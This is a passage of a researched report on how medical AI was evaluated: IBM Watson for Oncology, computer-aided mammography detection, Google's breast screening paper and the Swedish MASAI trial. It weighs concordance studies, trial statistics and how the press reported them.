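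The doctors' opinions may not have been independent of Watson's advice either. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, the advice appeared on a large screen while five doctors discussed the case with the patient. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, said it would be humiliating for senior doctors to insist on another treatment despite the data displayed. That pressure makes agreement a poor test of the software. All three South Korean studies in the pool came from this hospital, and Zhou and colleagues list them among the seven that did not use blinding or did not describe it. Their view that this would not affect the results seems optimistic.

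Some researchers tried to go beyond counting how often Watson and doctors agreed. A Dutch protocol, *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, proposed scoring each treatment option against the national guideline on a scale from −2 to +2. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined whether agreement was related to prognosis in Chinese patients with gastric cancer. But even a clear link would prove little in a retrospective study, because doctors and software tend to agree on straightforward cases, and those patients are likely to live longer whoever chooses the treatment. In the pooled data on gastric cancer, agreement was 69% for stages I to III and 42% for stage IV.

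Concordance is a reasonable first check before a trial, because a system that rarely agreed with good specialists would be alarming. High concordance also supports the claim that Watson could save time. S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal said that for every case his 20-doctor board discussed, there were five it could not. If Watson reliably gave the board's answer in seconds, those five patients might benefit. To show that, the hospital would have to compare how such patients fared with and without Watson.

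### The separate project at MD Anderson

News reports often confuse Watson for Oncology with the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, tried to build with IBM. MD Anderson signed its first contract, for $2.4 million, in June 2012. It covered advice on one group of blood cancers. When The Texas Tribune (2013) covered the public announcement, the project was part of the hospital's "Moon Shots" programme against cancer.

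The hospital then added five types of leukaemia and later lung cancer, and extended IBM's contract 12 times. University auditors reported in early 2017 that the hospital had spent about $62 million. Ars Technica reports that about $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultancy PwC, which was meant to write a business plan. Only one of the seven service agreements had gone through competitive bidding, according to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*. The hospital had set some fees just below the level that required approval from the university's regents. It had also spent donations before they arrived, which left a deficit of $11.59 million.

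No patient was treated on the system's advice outside a pilot, and IBM stopped supporting the system in September 2016. MD Anderson had moved to Epic's record system that year, and nobody had adapted the software to read the new records. According to CIO, IBM and the university agreed that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

The auditors said that they were judging contracts and not the science. According to the University of Texas System's *Annual Audit Report Fiscal Year 2017*, they found that the procurement rules were sound but "not consistently applied". IBM made the same point about the audit's scope in a statement that Engadget printed in full in *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017), but in the next paragraph it cited the audit as having found 90% accuracy in lung cancer. The auditors had only recorded what cancer staff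 told them about an internal pilot, and those staff had added that the system needed significant updating before further tests. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* describes the 90% as agreement with experts, so it was another concordance figure.

The overspending is therefore weak evidence of whether Watson for Oncology worked, and the technical problems are more relevant. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records was much harder than anyone had expected, and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which subgroups respond to which drugs. Without far more data, neither system could have produced the new insights that IBM was advertising.

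### The internal slides

In July 2018 STAT published extracts from two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, then the deputy chief health officer of Watson Health, had given to IBM's managers a year earlier. According to the slides, company specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one case, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label prominently warns that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

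Norden blamed the way Watson was trained. Nobody had consulted a statistician about the number of training cases, and some of Sloan Kettering's choices departed from the standard American guidelines. A doctor at the Florida hospital had told IBM, "We bought it for marketing", and said it was no use for most cases.

Norden also wrote that IBM's concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" now that the product was on sale. Yet when STAT asked him for its 2017 article whether IBM should have run a trial first, he compared Watson to a parachute, which nobody tests in a randomised trial. The comparison is weak because almost everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, whereas choosing one established cancer regimen over another usually changes survival by too little for doctors to see without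 a trial.

IBM replied that it had issued 11 software updates in the past year and added national guidelines. Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding patient was part of system testing, not a real person, and DiSanzo repeated this in a blog post that August. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back Watson cancer projects, Kelly published a rebuttal, excerpted in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018). Two of his examples of patient benefit, from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the University of North Carolina, concerned Watson for Genomics, a different product. He also said IBM's three cancer tools together were in use at 230 organisations. Weeks earlier, IBM had given STAT the same number for Watson for Oncology alone.

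Watson for Oncology never recovered its reputation. In 2022 IBM sold the whole Watson Health division to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

### Regulators and journals

Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean researcher and investor, told STAT that neither South Korean nor U.S. regulators required IBM to run a clinical trial before selling the system. In the United States, the likely reason from 2016 was the new legal exemption for decision support. DiSanzo said the product "does not diagnose" and offers options to physicians, which fits that exemption well.

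Watson for Oncology fits less well with the condition that doctors must be able to check the basis of a recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said that Watson sometimes suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but cited a study of patients whose cancer had. He could see that the evidence did not match his patient but could not find out why the software had chosen the drug. Pilar Ossorio, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, argued that IBM should have had to prove Watson's safety and efficacy before selling it.

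Medical journals were slow to object. *M. D. Anderson Breaks With IBM Watson* (Schmidt, 2017), a news article in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, raised questions about AI in oncology in May 2017, about two years after commercial use began. The Dutch protocol followed in 2018. Most of the detailed criticism came from reporters, and the Danish hospital's own test did more to protect its patients than any journal article.

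### Only an aid, and no recorded harm

IBM and Sloan Kettering both stressed that the doctor always made the final decision. This is a fair defence in a well-staffed hospital, where an oncologist would almost certainly have spotted the bevacizumab error. But a tool that experts can safely ignore is of little use to them. In a lung cancer case that STAT described at Jupiter, the doctors had already chosen the chemotherapy that Watson recommended.

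Watson had most to offer hospitals without experts, but the defence fails there. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed the software's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Its patients may well have done better than they would have with an unaided generalist, which is the best argument for the product. But nobody on the staff was qualified to notice a dangerous recommendation. The hospital needed evidence that following Watson's advice was safe, and a concordance rate from a specialist centre in India could not show that.

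The evidence does not establish that nobody was harmed. STAT wrote only that the slides did not mention harm to patients. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) changed this to "no patients were harmed". The bleeding patient may have been hypothetical, as Sloan Kettering believed, but customers as well as IBM's own staff had reported unsafe advice, so some errors may have arisen outside internal testing.

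Harm from a poor treatment recommendation is hard to detect. If a patient receives the second-best drug and the cancer returns, the relapse looks like any other, and no one files a report. Researchers could have detected the harm only by comparing the outcomes of patients treated with and without Watson's advice. By September 2017, hospitals on five continents had signed up to use Watson, but IBM had not completed such a study.

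## Breast screening software before the randomised trials

American radiologists were using computer-aided detection (CAD) software to help them read mammograms more than a decade before IBM began selling Watson for Oncology. The software marks spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs a closer look.

### How computer-aided detection spread

In 1998 the FDA approved a computer-aided detection (CAD) system from R2 Technology through premarket approval, its most demanding route. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Around that time Congress required Medicare to cover it, and in 2002 Medicare raised the payment. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare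 patients' screening mammograms.

The early studies in favour of computer-aided detection (CAD) took place in laboratories and measured whether the software marked the cancers on selected mammograms. It often did, but a program can also do this by marking almost everything. Lehman and colleagues calculated that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women and put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. To benefit, the radiologist would have to dismiss all the false marks and act on the mark on the extra cancer.

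Medicare began paying for CAD before anyone had shown that it helped in ordinary clinics, partly because Congress had settled coverage by law. It paid for each mammogram whether or not the software changed the reading. Clinics also had no way of noticing that the software wasn't helping. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year finds about eight cancers, so even a 20% improvement would add only one or two, well within the normal variation from year to year. In 2005 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, said it needed more information before it could judge CAD's effect, but by then adoption was well under way.

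### The 2007 and 2015 studies

The first large test in everyday practice came nine years after approval. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, used records of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. After seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that period, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician, and PPV fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. False alarms rose from about 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate did not change, as Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports. Fenton told Health Imaging, for *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*, that it was unfortunate the software had "proliferated so widely before we are certain of its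 benefits".

The evidence in favour of CAD included a study by Matthew Gromet, who compared different ways of reading 231,221 mammograms and found that CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. In AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, Gromet argued that most American practices could not afford a second reader and that CAD offered "comparable benefit". His study relied on historical controls, so other changes over time could have affected the result.

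A British randomised trial by Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, provided stronger evidence. It enrolled 31,057 women and had most of their mammograms read both by one reader with computer-aided detection (CAD) and by two readers without it. The single reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and the two readers found 199, although the single reader recalled slightly more women. This suggests that CAD can help a radiologist who uses it carefully in a trial, but it doesn't show that radiologists in busy American clinics were using it that way.

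Lehman and colleagues examined those clinics with a much larger data set. Earlier American studies had dealt largely with film mammograms and radiologists new to the software. This one covered 625,625 mammograms, all digital, that 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
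| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The only significant difference in the table is the last one. Ductal carcinoma in situ is a growth confined to the milk ducts, and finding more of it without finding more invasive cancer may only lead to more unnecessary treatment. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

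The loss of specificity that Fenton had measured no longer appeared, possibly because radiologists had learned to ignore the CAD marks. Ignoring them would remove the benefit along with the harm. A 2014 reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite found that the marks had no overall influence on radiologists.

The result for the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD was more worrying. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. An earlier experiment had found that radiologists were less likely to report a visible lesion if the software had not marked it, so missing marks may have reassured these radiologists. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the comparison rests on relatively few unaided readings. They may also have saved the software for harder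 cases.

By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per mammogram for computer-aided detection (CAD) and many private insurers were paying more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* is adapted from Fenton's commentary on the new study.

### Google's 2020 paper

Older CAD programs relied largely on features that engineers had chosen. The next generation used deep learning, in which a neural network learns what cancer looks like from many mammograms with known outcomes. The best-known example appeared in *Nature* on 1 January 2020. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020) tested Google's system on archived mammograms from two countries. The British set covered 25,856 women and was meant to represent the screening population. The American set covered 3,097 women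 from one centre, 22% of whom had cancer.

The researchers compared the system with the decisions radiologists had made at the time. HealthDay's *AI system outperforms radiologists in breast cancer prediction* (2020) reports that false positives fell by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 points in the British data, and false negatives fell by 9.4 and 2.7 points. In a separate comparison, six radiologists read a sample of the American mammograms, and the system's AUROC was 0.115 higher than their average.

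If ten in every 1,000 women had cancer, the 2.7-point fall in the British false-negative rate would mean only one more cancer found for about every 3,700 women screened. That fall was measured against the first of the two British readers. The researchers claimed only non-inferiority to the decision that both readers had reached together, which determines a woman's care in Britain.

The larger American improvement has a different weakness, because the radiologists' sensitivity was unusually low. When the researchers trained the system on British data alone and tested it on the American women, its sensitivity was 56% against the radiologists' 48%. Lehman and colleagues had found a sensitivity of 87% for American radiologists working without CAD. Part of the gap between the two groups of radiologists probably arises because McKinney's team counted every cancer diagnosed within 27 months of the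 mammogram, while Lehman's counted those found within 12, and some of the later tumours may not have been visible at screening.

The press mostly reported that the system outperformed radiologists, as HealthDay did in its headline. Interventional News specified expert radiologists in *AI system outperforms expert radiologists in detecting breast cancer*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI*, written for people who work in radiology, said only that AI could be as effective as radiologists. The bolder headlines were close to the researchers' own words. The abstract describes a system "capable of surpassing human experts", although nobody had yet used it to screen a patient.

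### The dispute over code and data

A month after publication, a group of computational scientists sent *Nature* a critique, which the journal published in October with a reply. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) argued that outsiders could not check the work. Google had not released its code, saying that it depended too heavily on internal tools and hardware. The written description did not make up for the missing code because it left out several hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how far the network adjusts itself after each batch of images. It also left out how the team had randomly altered the training images, which can change a model's accuracy considerably.

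The critics accepted that patient data are sensitive, but said this did not excuse withholding code. If Google could not share the mammograms, they said, it could release the model's prediction and the true outcome for each case so that others could redo the statistics, or at least let some trusted independent researchers examine the data. Without such steps, they wrote, the paper became "a promotion of a closed technology". In iStart's *Google's AI cancer-spotting claims under microscope*, Haibe-Kains also blamed the journals, which he described as vulnerable to AI hype and liable to lower their standards for it.

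McKinney and six colleagues replied that the British data set, the larger of the two, was open to any researcher who applied. An American hospital system had shared the other after an ethics review, and Google had no right to pass it on. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They would not release the rest of the code, because most of the system used building blocks Google had already made public and the remainder was mainly for running Google's own computers. They also would not release the finished model. Regulators would probably class it as a medical device, so people might misuse an unapproved copy, and its parameters might reveal information about the patients in the training data. They added that medical technology has to pay for itself.

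The critics were clearly right about the missing settings, since Google then provided them. Google's refusal to hand out an unapproved medical device was also reasonable. But it answered the two more modest requests, for case-by-case predictions and for supervised access by outsiders, only with a general caution about sharing anything derived from patient data. A contract allowing an independent team to run the model on its own mammograms would have avoided most of the risks that Google described. Such a test also matters more to a hospital than the code. Researchers at Michigan could expose the faults of Epic's sepsis model without rebuilding it because their hospital was already running it.

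### The review for British screening policy

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government on screening, commissioned researchers at the University of Warwick to find out whether AI was ready for the national breast programme. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues published their review, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, in the *BMJ* in September 2021. They searched for studies published since 2010 and screened 4,016 records. They included only studies that tested AI on mammograms from places that had not supplied its training data, which left 12 studies of 131,822 women. None had tested AI prospectively in a screening programme.

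Three of the studies, covering 79,910 women, compared AI with the radiologists' original decisions. Of the 36 systems tested, 34 (94%) were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

| Data | What the researchers compared | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68,008 Swedish women | Specificity, at the first reader's sensitivity | 88.0% (best single system) | 96.7% |
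| 68,008 Swedish women | Specificity, at the two readers' joint sensitivity | 81.2% (best single system) | 98.5% |
| 8,805 Swedish women | Sensitivity, at the first reader's specificity | 81.9%, 67.0% and 67.4% (three commercial systems) | 77.4% (first reader), 85.0% (joint decision) |
| 3,097 American women | Sensitivity and specificity | 56.2% and 84.3% (Google) | 48.1% and 80.8% |

The second row shows why AI was not ready to work alone. Among 1,000 women without cancer, the two Swedish readers would have recalled 15 by mistake, and the best AI system 188.

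The 94% figure is less informative than it looks because 31 of the 36 systems were entries in a single competition, the DREAM challenge, and few of those would ever have reached a hospital. One of the three commercial products beat the first reader and the other two did much worse, so the choice of product mattered a great deal. But the Swedish researchers kept the products anonymous, which, as Freeman and colleagues complain, makes the result useless to anyone deciding what to buy.

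The review also left out simulations that combined AI scores with radiologists' decisions. Some looked promising. In the DREAM data, combining eight of the best systems with the first reader raised specificity from 96.7% to 98.5% without losing sensitivity. Google's claim that its system could cut the second reader's workload by 88% also came from a simulation. Freeman and colleagues excluded such results because they rest on assumptions about how radiologists would respond to the software. Experience with CAD supports that decision, since its laboratory results did not carry over to clinics where radiologists had to sort through the marks.

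Four studies tested a more modest use, in which AI picks out the mammograms least likely to show cancer so that radiologists can skip them or read them only once. In three of the studies, the software set aside 53%, 45% and 50% of women as low risk. These groups included 10%, 4% and 0%, respectively, of the cancers that radiologists had found. Only one of the four studies fixed its cut-off in advance, and at that cut-off the software would have set aside 13 of 113 cancers. The others tried a range of cut-offs on the same women they reported results for, which tends to overstate how well the software performs.

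### Enriched test sets and missing follow-up

Freeman and colleagues rated most of the evidence as poor. Their main criticism of patient selection was enrichment, the practice of adding extra cancer cases to a test set. Without enrichment, a study that needed 100 cancers would have to collect about 14,000 screening mammograms. In the enriched studies, the proportion of women with cancer ranged from 7.4% to 73.8%.

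The harm depends on how researchers choose the extra cases. Including every cancer from a clinic and a random sample of its normal mammograms does limited damage, because the mix of easy and difficult cancers stays realistic and statisticians can adjust for the inflated proportion of cancers. Hand-picking cases does more. Three studies measured whether AI assistance helped radiologists, and the largest gain, 11 points of sensitivity, came from the study that used only cancers radiologists had missed the first time, a selection that strongly favoured the software.

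Enrichment may also change how radiologists behave, since they see far more cancers than in normal screening. Radiologists also read differently in laboratory conditions, where their decisions affect no patient. In five small studies, with 1,086 women in total, radiologists read the test mammograms in such conditions. In all five, AI or radiologists using AI did better than radiologists working alone, the opposite of the pattern in the larger studies.

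The second major problem is verification bias, which arises when the test under study does not determine who gets a definite diagnosis. In archived data, only women whom the original radiologists recalled had a biopsy. Suppose the radiologists cleared a woman, the software flags her old mammogram, and a doctor finds a tumour 18 months after the screening. If the study followed women for only 12 months, the researchers count the software's correct warning as a false alarm. Short follow-up can also favour the software. If both the software and the radiologists miss a tumour, and the study ends before symptoms appear, the woman counts as correctly cleared.

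Seven of the 12 studies followed women with negative results for less than two years, although many programmes screen only every two or three years. Freeman and colleagues thought that the combined effect was probably to overstate AI's sensitivity and understate its specificity. Some of AI's apparent false alarms in the Swedish data may therefore have been real cancers. Such cancers cannot account for most of the gap, though, because the best system's specificity was 17 points below that of the two readers, and autopsy studies suggest that about 4% of women die with a breast cancer that did not kill them. A prospective study would remedy the problem by recalling every woman whom either the software or a radiologist flags, so that the cases each one flags get the same check.

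### What the committee decided

Freeman and colleagues concluded that the evidence was "a long way from having the quality and quantity required" for clinical use. They acknowledged that developers might already have replaced the versions tested, but this gave the committee no grounds to recommend newer versions that had not been tested.

The UK National Screening Committee accepted the finding and did not recommend AI for reading mammograms. Its announcement, *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021), went a little further than the review by saying that humans were still better than technology at spotting possible cancers. The reviewers held that the evidence did not yet allow a judgement about AI's accuracy in screening programmes.

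In a later article, *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence*, the committee stressed maintaining or improving specificity. For every 100,000 women screened, a drop of one percentage point in specificity means that about 1,000 more women without cancer are called back.

*Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025), a newer systematic review, notes that evidence has grown quickly since then. Freeman and colleagues had already found two randomised trials under way in 2021. One, the Swedish MASAI trial, was testing whether a single radiologist could safely read the mammograms that AI rated as low risk.

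## The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening

Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which the Swedish Cancer Society and Swedish public bodies funded. Most studies in the 2021 review had run software over old mammograms. In MASAI, the software helped determine how radiologists read new ones, and the researchers then waited two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

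### How the trial worked

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 106,106 women came for routine screening at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and only 172 declined to take part. After a radiographer had taken a woman's mammogram, the image archive randomly assigned it to one of two groups. The women and the radiographers did not know which group it was in, but the radiologists did. The trial had no exclusion criteria, so its 105,934 participants closely resembled the women a screening programme normally sees.

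In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. The second could see the first one's verdict, which is normal practice in that region.

In the other group, Transpara version 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. ScreenPoint had calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of mammograms would get each score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the mammogram without them. The radiologists made the final decision on every woman, with instructions to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

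The MASAI team deliberately let radiologists see the risk score as they read. Lång and colleagues reasoned that knowing cancer is rare among low scores and common among high ones would lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms in the first group and look harder in the second. The team was trying to exploit a kind of influence that researchers usually treat as a hazard, while accepting that radiologists might come to rely too much on the software over time.

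The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Most women in the AI group would have one reader instead of two, which risked missing more cancers, so the researchers designed a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%. AI-supported reading would pass if the trial could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the control group's. The researchers chose that margin by weighing missed cancers against the reading time saved, and calculated that they needed 100,000 women. A secondary hypothesis was that AI would reduce interval cancers.

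The MASAI researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5.

### Less reading and more cancers

The trial's first paper, published in August 2023, reported the results of the safety check. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. At 50 mammograms an hour, that would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, but the team did not measure the time saved. The radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 women. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so Lång and colleagues concluded only that detection had not fallen. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

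The software had sorted the mammograms well.

| Risk score | Women in the AI group | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (one reader) | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |
| 8–9 (one reader) | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |
| No score, because the software failed | 306 | 5 | 0 |

Radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 low-scoring mammograms they read. A health service might want to let the software clear those women without a radiologist, but MASAI did not test that. The table counts only detected cancers, so it cannot show how many the readers missed among the low-scoring mammograms.

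*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the second publication, covered the whole trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women in the AI group, but with only seven more false alarms. The AI group still needed 44.2% fewer readings.

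The 29% gain was larger than the 20% in the first report. Subtracting the first figures from the second gives about 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among roughly the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the software and come to trust it more. Chance may also have contributed, and the 2023 count was quick and preliminary.

### The interval cancer result

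*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the trial's main outcome. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (93 women). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

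The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, the source of the widely quoted "12% fewer". Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The whole confidence interval was below 1.20, as the non-inferiority test required. Because it was not entirely below 1.00, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

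The same result looks like this for 100,000 women, taking the control group's rate as the baseline:

| | Interval cancers per 100,000 women |
|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 176 |
| With AI, best estimate | 155 |
| With AI, range the data allow | about 114 to 208 |
| Most the trial would accept with AI | 211 |

AI narrowly met the trial's target, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group. If there had been 84, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.21 and the trial would have missed its target, according to a standard calculation that reproduces the published interval. Such a small margin is a good reason to want a second trial.

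The result also does not show that the two methods are equally good. The best estimate is still a modest reduction with AI, but MASAI was too small to confirm a reduction of that size. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12% from these rates.

### From "non-inferior" to "12% fewer"

In the summary of the *Lancet* paper, Gommers and colleagues describe the main outcome only as "non-inferior". They also report fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive "non-luminal A" subtypes (43 against 59). They introduce these counts with "descriptively", meaning that they did not test the differences. The summary's closing interpretation mentions "fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics" without that qualification.

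The press release went further. The version published as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. ScreenPoint promoted the same figure, along with 27% fewer aggressive cancers, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical’s Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*. The 27% comes from comparing 43 aggressive cancers with 59. By the same calculation as before, its confidence interval runs from roughly half as many to 8% more, so this difference could also be due to chance.

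News outlets varied in how accurately they reported the interval cancer result. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) got it right in the headline. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors, claimed a reduction in the headline *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, but the opening of its *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* correctly has "noninferior". Burge (2026), in *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection rate*, told Australian family doctors that women screened with AI were 12% less likely to get a diagnosis in the years after their screen. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers, which is wrong. Allegretto's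 headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reversed the finding.

How much this matters depends on why a programme wants the software. A European programme that is short of radiologists can already use a method that is not much worse than double reading and takes 44% less reading. An expert panel made roughly this judgement in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which calls the 12% reduction in interval cancers nonsignificant but still expects AI-supported reading to have a place in screening. A clinic that already uses one reader has no second reading to save, so it would buy the software to catch more of the dangerous cancers. Evidence that AI-supported reading is no worse than double reading is a much weaker reason to buy it for that purpose.

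### What the extra cancers were

Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening at Queen Mary University of London, raised this possibility in 2023 in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial*. The first report showed 60 in situ (non-invasive) cancers in the AI group and 38 in the control group. Duffy wanted to see the cancers broken down by grade and subtype.

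Hernström and colleagues published that breakdown in 2025, and much of it is reassuring. The AI group had 21 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, of which 12 were high grade, the kind likely to become invasive, and none were low grade. Radiologists using AI also found 53 more invasive cancers. They found 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 in the group screened without AI. Older computer-aided detection had found more in situ disease but no more invasive cancer.

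Other results are less reassuring. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 cases in the AI group and 67 in the control group. The nine other extra in situ cases were of intermediate grade, and the researchers accept that these could add to overdiagnosis, though the numbers are small. The AI group had fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram (31 against 40).

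Putting the 2025 and 2026 results together makes the open question clearer.

| Cancers | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive, found at screening | 270 | 217 |
| In situ, found at screening | 68 | 45 |
| Interval | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

Doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, although randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours at the start. Chance may explain a few. The others were either tumours found early with AI, which in the control group would be found at a later screening, or tumours that would never have been found without it. It is not yet possible to distinguish the two, because MASAI has reported on only one screening round. If AI mostly leads to earlier diagnosis, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group at the next screening.

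This also affects how to read the rise in sensitivity, the most impressive result in the *Lancet* paper. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, leaving 93 in each group, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. This extreme case almost certainly did not happen, but it shows that sensitivity can improve a good deal without any woman being better off.

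The best hint of benefit is that the AI group had fewer large tumours. Counting both screening and interval cancers, 82 women in the AI group had a tumour of stage T2 or above (generally more than 2 cm across), compared with 96 in the control group. Earlier detection would produce this pattern, but the difference is again small enough to be due to chance.

### The experts' reservations and the team's answers

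Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, gave the fullest list of the trial's limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The team did not record race or ethnicity. Two years of follow-up give little evidence about long-term outcomes, and the results so far do not cover cost-effectiveness. Miranda Gómez still thought the trial could change how screening programmes work.

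The American radiologists Hall interviewed were most concerned about whether the result would hold elsewhere. Amy Patel of the University of Kansas said that American centres, which usually use a single reader, would need their own trials. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh and Stamatia Destounis, who runs a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, noted that nobody knows whether the gains will last beyond one round. Berg was less worried about the software, which she said researchers had validated widely in other populations.

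The MASAI team concedes most of these points and partly answers some. On diversity, Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35% of the population the trial drew on has an immigrant background. On experience, Lång and colleagues say that only one of the 16 radiologists had less than two years in breast imaging. They also argue that differences between AI systems probably matter less than differences between radiologists. The commercial products in the 2021 review differed widely in accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that argument.

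Software updates are a harder problem because the trial tested version 1.7.0 and hospitals will buy something newer. The team is storing the trial's mammograms so that it can run later versions on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This is a sensible safeguard against a version that performs worse, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to a new version, and the trial's design depended on their response to the software. Economic analyses were under way in 2025.

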